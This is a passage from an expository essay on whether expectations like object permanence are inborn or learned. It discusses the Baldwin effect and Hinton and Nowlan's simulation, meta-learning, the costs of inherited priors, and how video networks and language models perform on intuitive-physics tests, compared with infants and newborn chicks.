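Suppose a perfect animal mates with a random one that has the right version of each gene half the time. The child is perfect only if all the genes it takes from the random parent are right. The chance of that is 1/2 if it takes one gene, 1/4 if it takes two, and so on. There are 19 possible cutting points, so the average chance is

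(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) / 19 ≈ 1/19

A perfect animal has a fitness of 20, so it supplies the first part of a child's genes about 20 times as often as an ordinary animal does. It therefore leaves about 20/19 perfect children that way, slightly more than one. Matings in which it supplies the second part bring the total close to two in a large population, so its genes spread fast.

Santos and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times with 1,000 animals that couldn't learn, and the perfect genes took over in 14 of the runs. With about 10,000 such animals, the genes would almost always take over. With 100,000, they took 28 generations on average to do so, about as long as with 1,000 animals that could learn.

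The learners could also make many more guesses than there were animals. A thousand animals with a thousand guesses each can make a million guesses per generation, nearly one for every possible setting of the brain. Hinton and Nowlan would answer that making a guess takes far fewer resources than producing an animal, which is true and a real advantage of learning.

The choice of numbers also favored the argument, as Belew (1990) discussed early on in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*. An animal with half of its 20 genes open has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings and 1,000 guesses. Santos and colleagues calculate that if the animals had 30 genes but still only 1,000 guesses, even a huge population would need over 1,000 generations.

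*The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) supports the original result, reporting that, with the original settings, learning makes the perfect genes about a million times as likely to take over. Differences in the starting populations probably explain much of the disagreement. Santos and colleagues gave their non-learners the right version of a gene half the time, but only a quarter of the genes were right in the original simulation. With a quarter, the chance that a random animal has all 20 right is one in 2⁴⁰, about a million times lower than with a half. So learning helps most when good variants are rare and the population is small.

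Real evolution may rarely face a fitness landscape with a single spike. Hinton and Nowlan accepted that the effect is of little interest if the landscape already has gentle hills. But a landscape can also have many peaks of different heights, and *Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks* (2019) describes work by Giles Mayley in which learning helped evolution search such a landscape.

Evidence from nature is thin. Santos and colleagues discuss dark-eyed juncos, small songbirds that settled on the California coast, perhaps because they could adjust the timing of their breeding. Nobody had shown that the change in timing had become genetic, so the juncos illustrate at most the first step of the Baldwin effect. Sabarís and colleagues see ample evidence that genetic assimilation happens in nature, but add that biologists still argue about how much it matters.

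The simulation also assumes that an animal can tell when it has found the right setting. Hinton and Nowlan point out that this ability must come first, and suggest that some traits that genes now specify began as goals of an ancestor's behaviour. For object permanence, an ancestor could have told that it had the right setting by catching prey that had gone behind a rock. It would have needed to want the prey and to notice when it had caught it, but not to understand that hidden things persist.

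### An outer loop and an inner loop

Hinton and Nowlan's simulation has two nested kinds of change. The inner loop is an animal's learning during its life. The outer loop is the slow change across generations in what animals start with, including their initial wiring, how fast they learn and what they attend to. In *Four Routes of Cognitive Evolution*, Heyes similarly separates natural selection that changes how a mental mechanism works from natural selection that only biases the mechanism's input. Heyes puts imprinting in the second group.

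In machine learning, training one learner in order to improve another learner's training is called meta-learning. Its basic objective is to find the starting point θ that makes this quantity small:

F(θ) = average over T of L_T(U(θ, D_T))

Here T is a task, which for an animal would be a lifetime in one particular environment. D_T is the experience the task provides, U is the learning process that turns the starting point and the experience into a trained learner, and L_T measures the trained learner's error on the task.

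In the earlier example, each experience moves a single setting in the brain, such as the pitch an animal prefers, a tenth of the way toward the right value. If the right value is 4 in half of all lifetimes and 6 in the other half, an animal that starts at 0 has an average squared error of (16 + 36) / 2 = 26 at birth. Each experience leaves nine-tenths of the error, so ten experiences multiply the squared error by 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, which reduces it to 3.2. An animal that starts at 5 has an average squared error of 1 at birth and 0.12 after ten experiences.

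The best starting point is therefore 5, even though 5 is never the right answer. The outer loop stores what the lifetimes have in common and leaves the inner loop to learn what varies. After 100 experiences, however, both animals have practically no error, so if they were scored only at the end, their scores would be almost the same and the outer loop would barely favor either starting point. The last few genes stayed open in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation for the same reason.

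Gradient-based meta-learning, such as a method called model-agnostic meta-learning, finds θ by calculus. It works out how a tiny change in the starting point would alter the error after learning, then moves the starting point in the direction that reduces the error:

θ(new) = θ − β × (slope of F at θ)

where β is the size of the step. To find the slope, the method has to trace the effect of the change through the steps of learning.

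Evolution works very differently from meta-learning. Mutation and mating vary the genes without any information about which changes would help, and the only feedback is how many offspring each animal leaves. Genes also don't specify one by one the connections that learning changes. Hinton and Nowlan note that converting a learned improvement into the right genetic change would mean working backwards through development and learning, which is very hard to compute. An animal is also harmed by its mistakes while it is learning, whereas the objective above counts only the final error. Meta-learning is useful for working out what a good inheritance would look like, but it is a poor model of how animals came to have one.

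### When a prior is worth inheriting

Kaznatcheev and Kording point out that no learning method is better than the others across all possible problems. An inherited prior helps only because the world an animal is born into resembles its ancestors' world. But this resemblance isn't enough to make inheritance worthwhile, because learning an ability might take few resources and encoding it in genes might take many.

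A rough comparison needs five quantities:

- q is the chance that an inherited answer is wrong in a given lifetime.
- E is the number of times in a life that the answer matters.
- M is the number of mistakes an animal makes before it learns the answer.
- k is the cost of one mistake.
- C is the cost of encoding the answer, which includes the selection needed to keep the genes intact against mutation.

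Evolution can also encode something that guides learning, such as a bias in attention or a source of practice. Let c be the cost of encoding the guide and m the number of mistakes that remain. If an animal can't unlearn a fixed answer, the three options cost it

Fix the answer: C + q × E × k

Leave it to learning: M × k

Guide the learning: c + m × k

and selection should favour the cheapest. Suppose an answer matters 1,000 times in a life, learning it takes 10 mistakes and encoding it is free. Fixing it then pays only if it is wrong in fewer than one lifetime in 100. *Asymmetrical Damage Partitioning in Bacteria* describes the same pattern in general terms: varied, flexible traits pay when conditions change, but if new conditions last, selection favours genetic control. If a single mistake is fatal, as it can be at a cliff edge, learning by mistakes isn't an option and even an expensive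 prior is worth having.

The expectation that objects are solid is a good candidate for genes to fix, because solid things blocked one another in every environment that any ancestor lived in, so q is practically zero. Early mistakes harm a chick more than a baby, so the comparison fits Versace and Vallortigara's suggestion that evolution may have left babies more to learn. But nobody knows C or c, so the comparison doesn't settle whether genes should fix the expectation or supply practice for it.

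By contrast, an animal has to learn the layout of its home, because each generation may grow up somewhere new and an inherited map would nearly always be wrong. But every home has distances and directions, and an animal can inherit a way of representing those, such as Spelke's place system.

A parent's face also differs from one lifetime to the next, so no genome can usefully store it. Yet a young animal needs to recognise its parent quickly, and in every generation the parent is usually the nearest creature with the right kind of head. That makes guided learning the most efficient option. A bias toward anything with a bird's head takes little genetic information to encode and leaves a chick with very few possible mistakes. Human newborns' bias toward faces could work in the same way. In both cases evolution has canalised the learning, so most young animals become attached to the right individual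 even though each has to learn who that is.

### Giving, helping and the Baldwin effect

The psychologists Tatone and Pomiechowska apply this reasoning to the concept of a social agent, someone who acts on objects for or with other people, as in giving. Spelke thinks infants form this concept at about ten months by learning language, which allows them to combine the agent system with the social system. Tatone and Pomiechowska reply that if infants everywhere acquire the concept, and if it matters as much to human life as it seems to, evolution should have produced dedicated mechanisms for learning it through the process known as the Baldwin effect.

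They also ask how the first people to use language could have acquired the concept, since nobody could have taught it to them. They point out that many animals feed their young, so those animals probably have specialised ways of recognising an offer of food. In studies they cite, infants treated an action as giving when an object passed from one character to another, even without other signs that the characters were interacting.

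Giving meets the first condition for a prior, since people in every generation have done it. But the fact that children reliably learn about giving isn't evidence that they have a dedicated mechanism for it. Every child sees people give things daily, so children could learn about giving the same way they learn that water is a liquid. Deaf children whose families don't sign could provide a partial test, because they see plenty of giving but get little language. If they understood giving at the usual age, that would count against Spelke's account, but it wouldn't show that the concept is inborn, since they might have learned it by watching.

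Spelke writes that hundreds of millions of years of evolution have shaped the core systems. Moore and Lewkowicz object to this whole style of explanation because natural selection changes how common a trait is in a population and can't shape any individual. Robert Lickliter and Thomas Berry introduced the term "phylogeny fallacy" in 1990 for a related mistake, treating development as the decoding of a genetic program produced by evolution (Hochman 2013, *The phylogeny fallacy and the ontogeny fallacy*). Evolutionary psychologists reply that they have always assumed that genes and environment build an animal together.

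The objection is correct that selection never sets a connection in any animal's brain. Selection only changes which genes are common, and each animal has to find its own setting, as in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. But the evolutionary explanation can still be right, because it answers a different question. Selection could explain why nearly every chick has genes that lead it to expect hidden objects to stay put, while development would explain how a chick gets from those genes to the expectation.

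Waddington's flies show why the second explanation is still needed after a trait has become hereditary. In one of the lines that no longer needed the heat shock, 67 per cent of the flies raised at 25 degrees had the broken vein, compared with 99 per cent of those raised at 18.

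## What machines learn with and without built-in core knowledge

If every infant could learn within weeks that hidden objects persist, natural selection would have had little reason to make that expectation inborn. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous for grammar, denies that infants could learn such things so easily. Applied to objects, it goes roughly like this:

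1. Within a few months of birth, infants expect hidden objects to persist.
2. What they have seen by then fits other expectations equally well, for example that things vanish behind screens and identical things come out.
3. A general learner, with no built-in bias toward lasting objects, would therefore not reach the expectation from an infant's experience.
4. So infants have such a bias built in.

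Engineers know what a network starts with and what data it receives, so they can test the claim that an infant's data are too limited for any general learner to acquire a given expectation. A single general network that learned the expectation from an infant's data would refute the claim. A network's failure would be much weaker evidence for it, because a different network might succeed.

A network that succeeds without built-in knowledge shows that learning can be enough, but not that infants learn the same way. For instance, networks can learn to judge depth from video, but rats raised in the dark avoid a drop without ever having seen one.

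### Objects put in by hand

In 2019 Kevin Smith, Spelke, Ullman, Tenenbaum and colleagues built the physics-engine idea into a program called ADEPT. A trained network converts each frame of a video into a list of objects with rough shapes, positions and speeds. A physics engine then runs many slightly different simulations of how these objects will move, and the program keeps the ones that best match the next frame. An object that goes behind a screen stays on the list, so ADEPT doesn't have to learn that hidden objects persist. It distinguished impossible scenes from possible ones better than standard networks did, and often as well as people did.

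PLATO, a 2022 system by Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind, had less built in. It received videos with the objects already outlined and gave each object its own code, a short list of numbers. It learned from the videos how these codes change over time. After as little as 28 hours of video, about three days of an infant's waking life, its prediction errors were larger for impossible events than for possible ones. A version that used one code for the whole scene did far worse.

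So a learner that starts with separate objects can learn a good deal of physics quickly. But the marked outlines solved much of the problem that infants face when they see a rod behind a block. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, point out that systems like these either have object permanence built in or are trained for it, which leaves open whether a general video network would learn it on its own.

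The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks AI needs more inborn structure of this kind. In a 2018 essay he disputed DeepMind's description of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, as starting from a blank slate. He wrote that its makers had given it the rules of the game and a method for searching ahead through possible moves. His list of what an AI system might start with includes representations of objects, paths and obstacles, an idea of cause, and a way to tell an individual from its kind.

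PLATO's need for separate object codes supports him. But the list also includes the assumption that a thing looks the same wherever it appears, and transformers now do very well at vision without that assumption built in.

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles based on core knowledge. A solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how one grid in each pair turns into the other, and makes the same change to a new grid. Chollet wanted to compare how efficiently people and machines learn new things, which is only fair if both start with the same knowledge. So he limited the puzzles to knowledge of objects, goals, counting and simple geometry, which, on Spelke's account, everyone has.

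Machines have since caught up. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best program in the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the original ARC test, scored 91.25 per cent, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner. A newer version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive worlds where players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent with the standard software, while EconoTimes (2026) reports 99.9 per cent with software adapted to OpenAI's system. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a similar jump in an earlier model's score to settings that let it keep its previous reasoning.

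GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, so its score is evidence that machines do not need hand-written rules about objects to solve such puzzles. The score is not evidence about infants, because the model learned from a vast amount of text written by people who already had core knowledge.

### Learning from video alone

A better test of the claim about infants' data is a network that learns only by watching. V-JEPA, a video network from Meta, trains as follows:

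1. Hide large blocks of a video.
2. An encoder network turns the visible parts into codes.
3. A predictor network uses these codes to guess the codes of the hidden parts.
4. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the real codes of the hidden parts, and training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to bring the guesses closer to them.

Nothing in this procedure refers to objects. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, adapted violation of expectation to it. They showed V-JEPA the start of a video and measured

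surprise = | p(f(past frames)) − f(later frames) |

where f is the encoder and p the predictor. "Surprise" here just means prediction error.

IntPhys is a set of simple animated scenes in matched pairs, one possible and one impossible. V-JEPA's prediction error was larger for the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. It scored 66 per cent on a second test, GRASP, and 62 per cent on a third, InfLevel. Untrained copies of the network stayed near chance, as did a network that predicts pixels instead of codes.

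Details of the training mattered little. Hiding random patches instead of large blocks lowered the IntPhys score by only about five points. A version trained on just 128 hours of tutorial videos still scored above 70 per cent on every property tested. An infant who is awake for ten hours a day sees that much in about 13 days. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a machine can come to understand intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge.

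The comparison with an infant is imperfect. Training processed the equivalent of 30 years of video regardless of the dataset's size, so the network was trained on each of the 128 hours about 2,000 times. V-JEPA also did no better than untrained networks on solidity, which was central to the screen experiment with five-month-olds.

### Impossible or just unusual?

A harder test soon raised doubts about the 98 per cent. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,416 realistic animated videos to test permanence, solidity, continuity and whether objects keep their shape. Each scene has four versions. For example, a ball rolling along a path should bounce off a brick in its way, but roll on if there is no brick. Rolling on is impossible in one case and normal in the other, so a program can't succeed just by treating one kind of motion as odd.

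The table gives accuracies in per cent. Guessing would score 50 on both tests.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos, which predicts the next piece of a video | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| People | Not given | 96.4 |

These are each network's best results from several settings. Objects in IntPhys 2 also stay hidden for longer, and V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, so part of the drop may be due to limited memory.

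Another possibility is that the networks were responding to unusual motion rather than to impossibility, since an object that jumps from one place to another involves both. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, separated the two by flipping videos or playing them backwards. A mirror image keeps the physics intact, whereas turning a video of a falling object upside down or playing it backwards does not. On GRASP, V-JEPA's errors rose for the upside-down and backward videos, as they should. On IntPhys, they rose for the mirror images instead.

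Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested V-JEPA 2 on a ball falling toward either a solid platform or a gap. The ball should stop on the platform and keep falling through the gap, but in both cases the network's prediction error was larger when the ball stopped.

This is much like the problem that Bogartz and colleagues found in the screen experiment, and similar arithmetic explains it. Let P be the extra error that an impossible event causes, and M the extra error that stopping causes. The impossible event minus the possible one gives

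Platform (the ball passes through, minus the ball stops): P − M

Gap (the ball stops in midair, minus the ball falls): P + M

The difference was negative for the platform and positive for the gap. On this simple model, the effect of stopping (M) must therefore be positive and larger than the effect of impossibility (P). When Hristov and colleagues used a single cut-off for calling an event impossible, V-JEPA 2 was right 81 per cent of the time for the gap and 27 per cent for the platform, an average of 54 per cent.

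Xie and Alanwar looked directly at what V-JEPA 2 retains about a hidden object. They made pairs of videos that were identical except in one hidden strip, where a moving ball was either still present or gone. The predictor had to fill in the strip, and they checked which version its guess resembled more. At the moment the ball disappeared, the guess of one version of the network was closer to "present" in 92 per cent of scenes. About a quarter of a second later, the figure was 0. All three sizes of V-JEPA 2 lost a moving ball within 0.3 seconds, and they kept a stationary one in only 13 to 41 per cent of scenes. (When almost everything else in the picture was hidden too, as in V-JEPA 2's original training, one of them kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds.)

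After a ball went into a box, the encoder's codes still contained enough information to show what was inside, so the information was lost in the predictor. When the rest of the picture is visible, the predictor may fill a gap with the surrounding background, which usually gives a good prediction.

That makes the training task more likely to be at fault than the data. Xie and Alanwar trained the encoder and predictor further on ordinary videos, including recordings of people handling things, with a block of the picture hidden throughout each clip. The network then kept track of a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. Other ways of hiding parts of the video led it to represent a hidden object as staying where it was last seen, even if it had been moving. So videos of everyday life contain evidence that hidden things persist, and what a network learns from those videos depends on what it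 has to predict.

A high score on IntPhys is poor evidence that a network has object permanence. After 3,000 steps of training on artificial scenes with balls in boxes, the predictor's guess contained the ball in all the scenes, up from 5 per cent, and its IntPhys score rose from 84 to 93 per cent. But training on scenes without boxes raised the score just as much, and the network still could not keep track of a ball in a box.

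Some researchers now deliberately train models to learn object permanence. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) presents a large set of training and test videos on permanence and solidity, based on tasks from cognitive science.

Networks may also contain information about physics that their outputs don't reveal. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied three video generators, which learn to turn random noise into realistic video. They ran this process backwards on real test videos and trained a simple classifier to tell from the network's internal activity whether an event was possible. On IntPhys and InfLevel, the classifier was right about 81 per cent of the time for the best generator, compared with 71 per cent for a version of V-JEPA 2.

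The classifier learned from videos that people had labelled possible or impossible. Infants get no such labels, so the result shows that learning from video can produce useful information about physics, but not that the learner can use it.

### Asking language models

Bordes and colleagues asked several multimodal language models, which take in pictures and video as well as text, whether the events in each IntPhys 2 video were plausible. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 56 per cent of the time overall and 64 per cent on the easiest scenes. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 54 per cent.

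In 2025 Yijiang Li and colleagues gave 230 such models questions on 12 basic abilities, including object permanence. Children develop simple abilities before complex ones, but the models were worse at the abilities that appear early in childhood than at those that appear late. Increasing model size improved the early abilities less than the late ones, or not at all. When the researchers changed a picture so that the familiar answer became wrong, many models still gave that answer, which suggests that they relied on shortcuts.

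These results come from models that much stronger ones have since replaced, so they may not apply to current systems. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares vision-language models with children on cognitive tasks, which is more informative here than comparing the models' scores with chance.

A language model's success or failure on a test of core knowledge is weak evidence about infants. These models learn mostly from text, so a model could answer correctly because its training text included the fact that hidden objects persist. A model that fails may have learned plenty of physics from text without connecting it to visual input.

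### A child's worth of video

Several research groups have recorded what young children see by putting cameras on their heads. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of such video from three children aged 6 to 32 months. It scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2, which is exactly chance. V-JEPA 2, which had trained on 1.73 million hours of other video, scored 52 per cent in the same comparison. (Bordes and colleagues' higher figure for it came from trying many settings.)

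Su and colleagues suggest that learning physics may require more than pictures, such as information about the learner's own movements. They may be right, but the result is weak evidence for their suggestion. A network trained on about 3,700 times as much video also scored close to chance, so the test can't show whether the children's video was too limited or the learning method was unsuitable.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) changed the method and got much better results in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. They trained a network on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children aged from about five months to five years. The network receives one full frame and a tenth of another from up to 450 milliseconds later, and has to predict the rest of the later frame. Its few visible patches aren't enough to show what things look like, so the network has to take appearance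 from the first frame and use the patches to work out how things have moved.

The researchers then got answers from the network without training it on any task. To find the edges of an object, they moved one small patch of it in the input and checked which other parts the network predicted would move with it. This method is close to Spelke's principle of cohesion. On a test called SpelkeBench, the network rivalled several systems trained on pictures in which people had marked the objects.

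In another test, a hand moved one or two objects, and the network had to predict what would happen, for example to an object resting on the one being moved. It was right almost every time in most categories. The test was fairly easy because a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the true later frame than the starting frame was.

The table compares the amount of video in these studies with an infant's experience, assuming ten waking hours a day.

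| Network and training video | Hours of video | Equivalent waking time | Result (guessing scores 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, tutorial videos | 128 | 13 days | Over 70% on each IntPhys property, 54% on IntPhys 2 |
| V-JEPA, three children | 472 | 47 days | 50% on IntPhys 2 |
| V-JEPA 2, mixed videos | 1.73 million | 474 years | 52% on IntPhys 2 |
| Aw and colleagues' network, 34 children | 868 | 87 days | Near 100% on most of the hand tests |
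| Aw and colleagues' network, one child | 132 | 13 days | Similar to the network above |

A version trained on a single pass through the one child's video, roughly in the order the child had lived it, did about as well. A single pass is far closer to an infant's experience than 2,000 repetitions.

This is good evidence that a fairly general learner can learn some expectations from a child's data, such as that the parts of an object move together. It is not evidence about hidden objects, because Aw and colleagues did not test object permanence. Their network compares only two frames and has no memory of earlier ones.

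Aw and colleagues' network isn't a blank slate either. It did substantially worse when they hid patches equally in both frames, so its success depended on the choice of learning task. Researchers also wrote the procedures for getting answers out of it, which Aw and colleagues compare to circuits that evolution might have wired in. They call their position a form of "architectural nativism", in which the learning method and the ways of using what it learns are inborn but the content is learned. The inborn parts could be small enough for a genome to specify.

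The children's videos may also give the network more help than a young infant gets. The single child was nine months old when the recordings began, well past the age at which infants pass many tests of object knowledge. A head camera records what the child turns to face, so any inborn bias toward hands, faces or moving things has shaped the data. The network is also trained on sharp images, while young infants have blurry vision.

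### Networks in a chick's chamber

The Woods know everything their chicks have seen, which nobody can record for a baby. They can therefore copy a chick's chamber in a video game engine and give a network the same surroundings. These experiments have had mixed results.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, moved a simulated chick around a virtual chamber containing a single turning object. They recorded 80,000 images from its point of view, a little over two hours at ten images a second, and trained transformers to represent images from the same 300 milliseconds more similarly. All but the smallest networks then recognised the object from new angles at least as well as real chicks had. Untrained networks did worst, and performance improved with more training images.

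Networks that reuse one set of weights across the whole picture did about seven points better still. So a built-in assumption about space helped, but the networks could learn without it.

*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) set simulated chicks a harder task. They had to learn to see and move at the same time, without labels or outside rewards. When one screen showed the object they had grown up with and the other was blank, real chicks spent 88 per cent of their time near the object, and all of them imprinted. Simulated chicks spent 59 per cent of their time near it, and 37 per cent of them imprinted. When the other screen showed a new object, 87 per cent of the real chicks recognised the familiar one from new angles, compared with 5 per cent of the simulated chicks.

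Three differences between the studies probably explain most of the gap:

- **What the network was trying to do.** The transformers learned to give similar codes to images that came close together in time. The simulated chicks earned rewards for finding things that were new to them, which is an odd way to produce an attachment to something familiar. A real chick inherits a drive to stay close to whatever it imprints on.
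- **Who chose the data.** The transformers received a ready-made stream of images from a moving camera. A simulated chick's own movements determined what it saw, so one that spent its time facing a wall learned mostly about the wall.
- **How the researchers tested it.** They trained a classifier on labelled pictures of both objects to read out the transformers' answers, though a version without labels also beat chance. The simulated chicks had to act on what they had learned by going to the right screen.

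The simulated chicks also had a much simpler visual system. But earlier work by the same group showed that similar networks can learn to recognise objects in these chambers, so weak vision is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The simulated chicks differed greatly from one another, even with the same learning method and surroundings, while the real chicks mostly turned out alike. In Waddington's terms, only the real chicks' development was canalised. A learning method that sometimes succeeds can show that learning is possible, but a model of how chicks develop should succeed nearly every time.

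These experiments test object recognition, which most researchers already think chicks learn. The Woods' newer experiment on hidden objects is a better test of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, because the chicks still expected hidden objects to stay put after seeing thousands of them jump.

A network with memory could learn from the same scenes, as seen by a simulated chick in the same chamber. If the network came to expect hidden objects to jump, chicks must have something it lacks, either an inborn expectation or training before hatching. A general learner could explain the chicks' behaviour if the network instead expected hidden objects to stay put.
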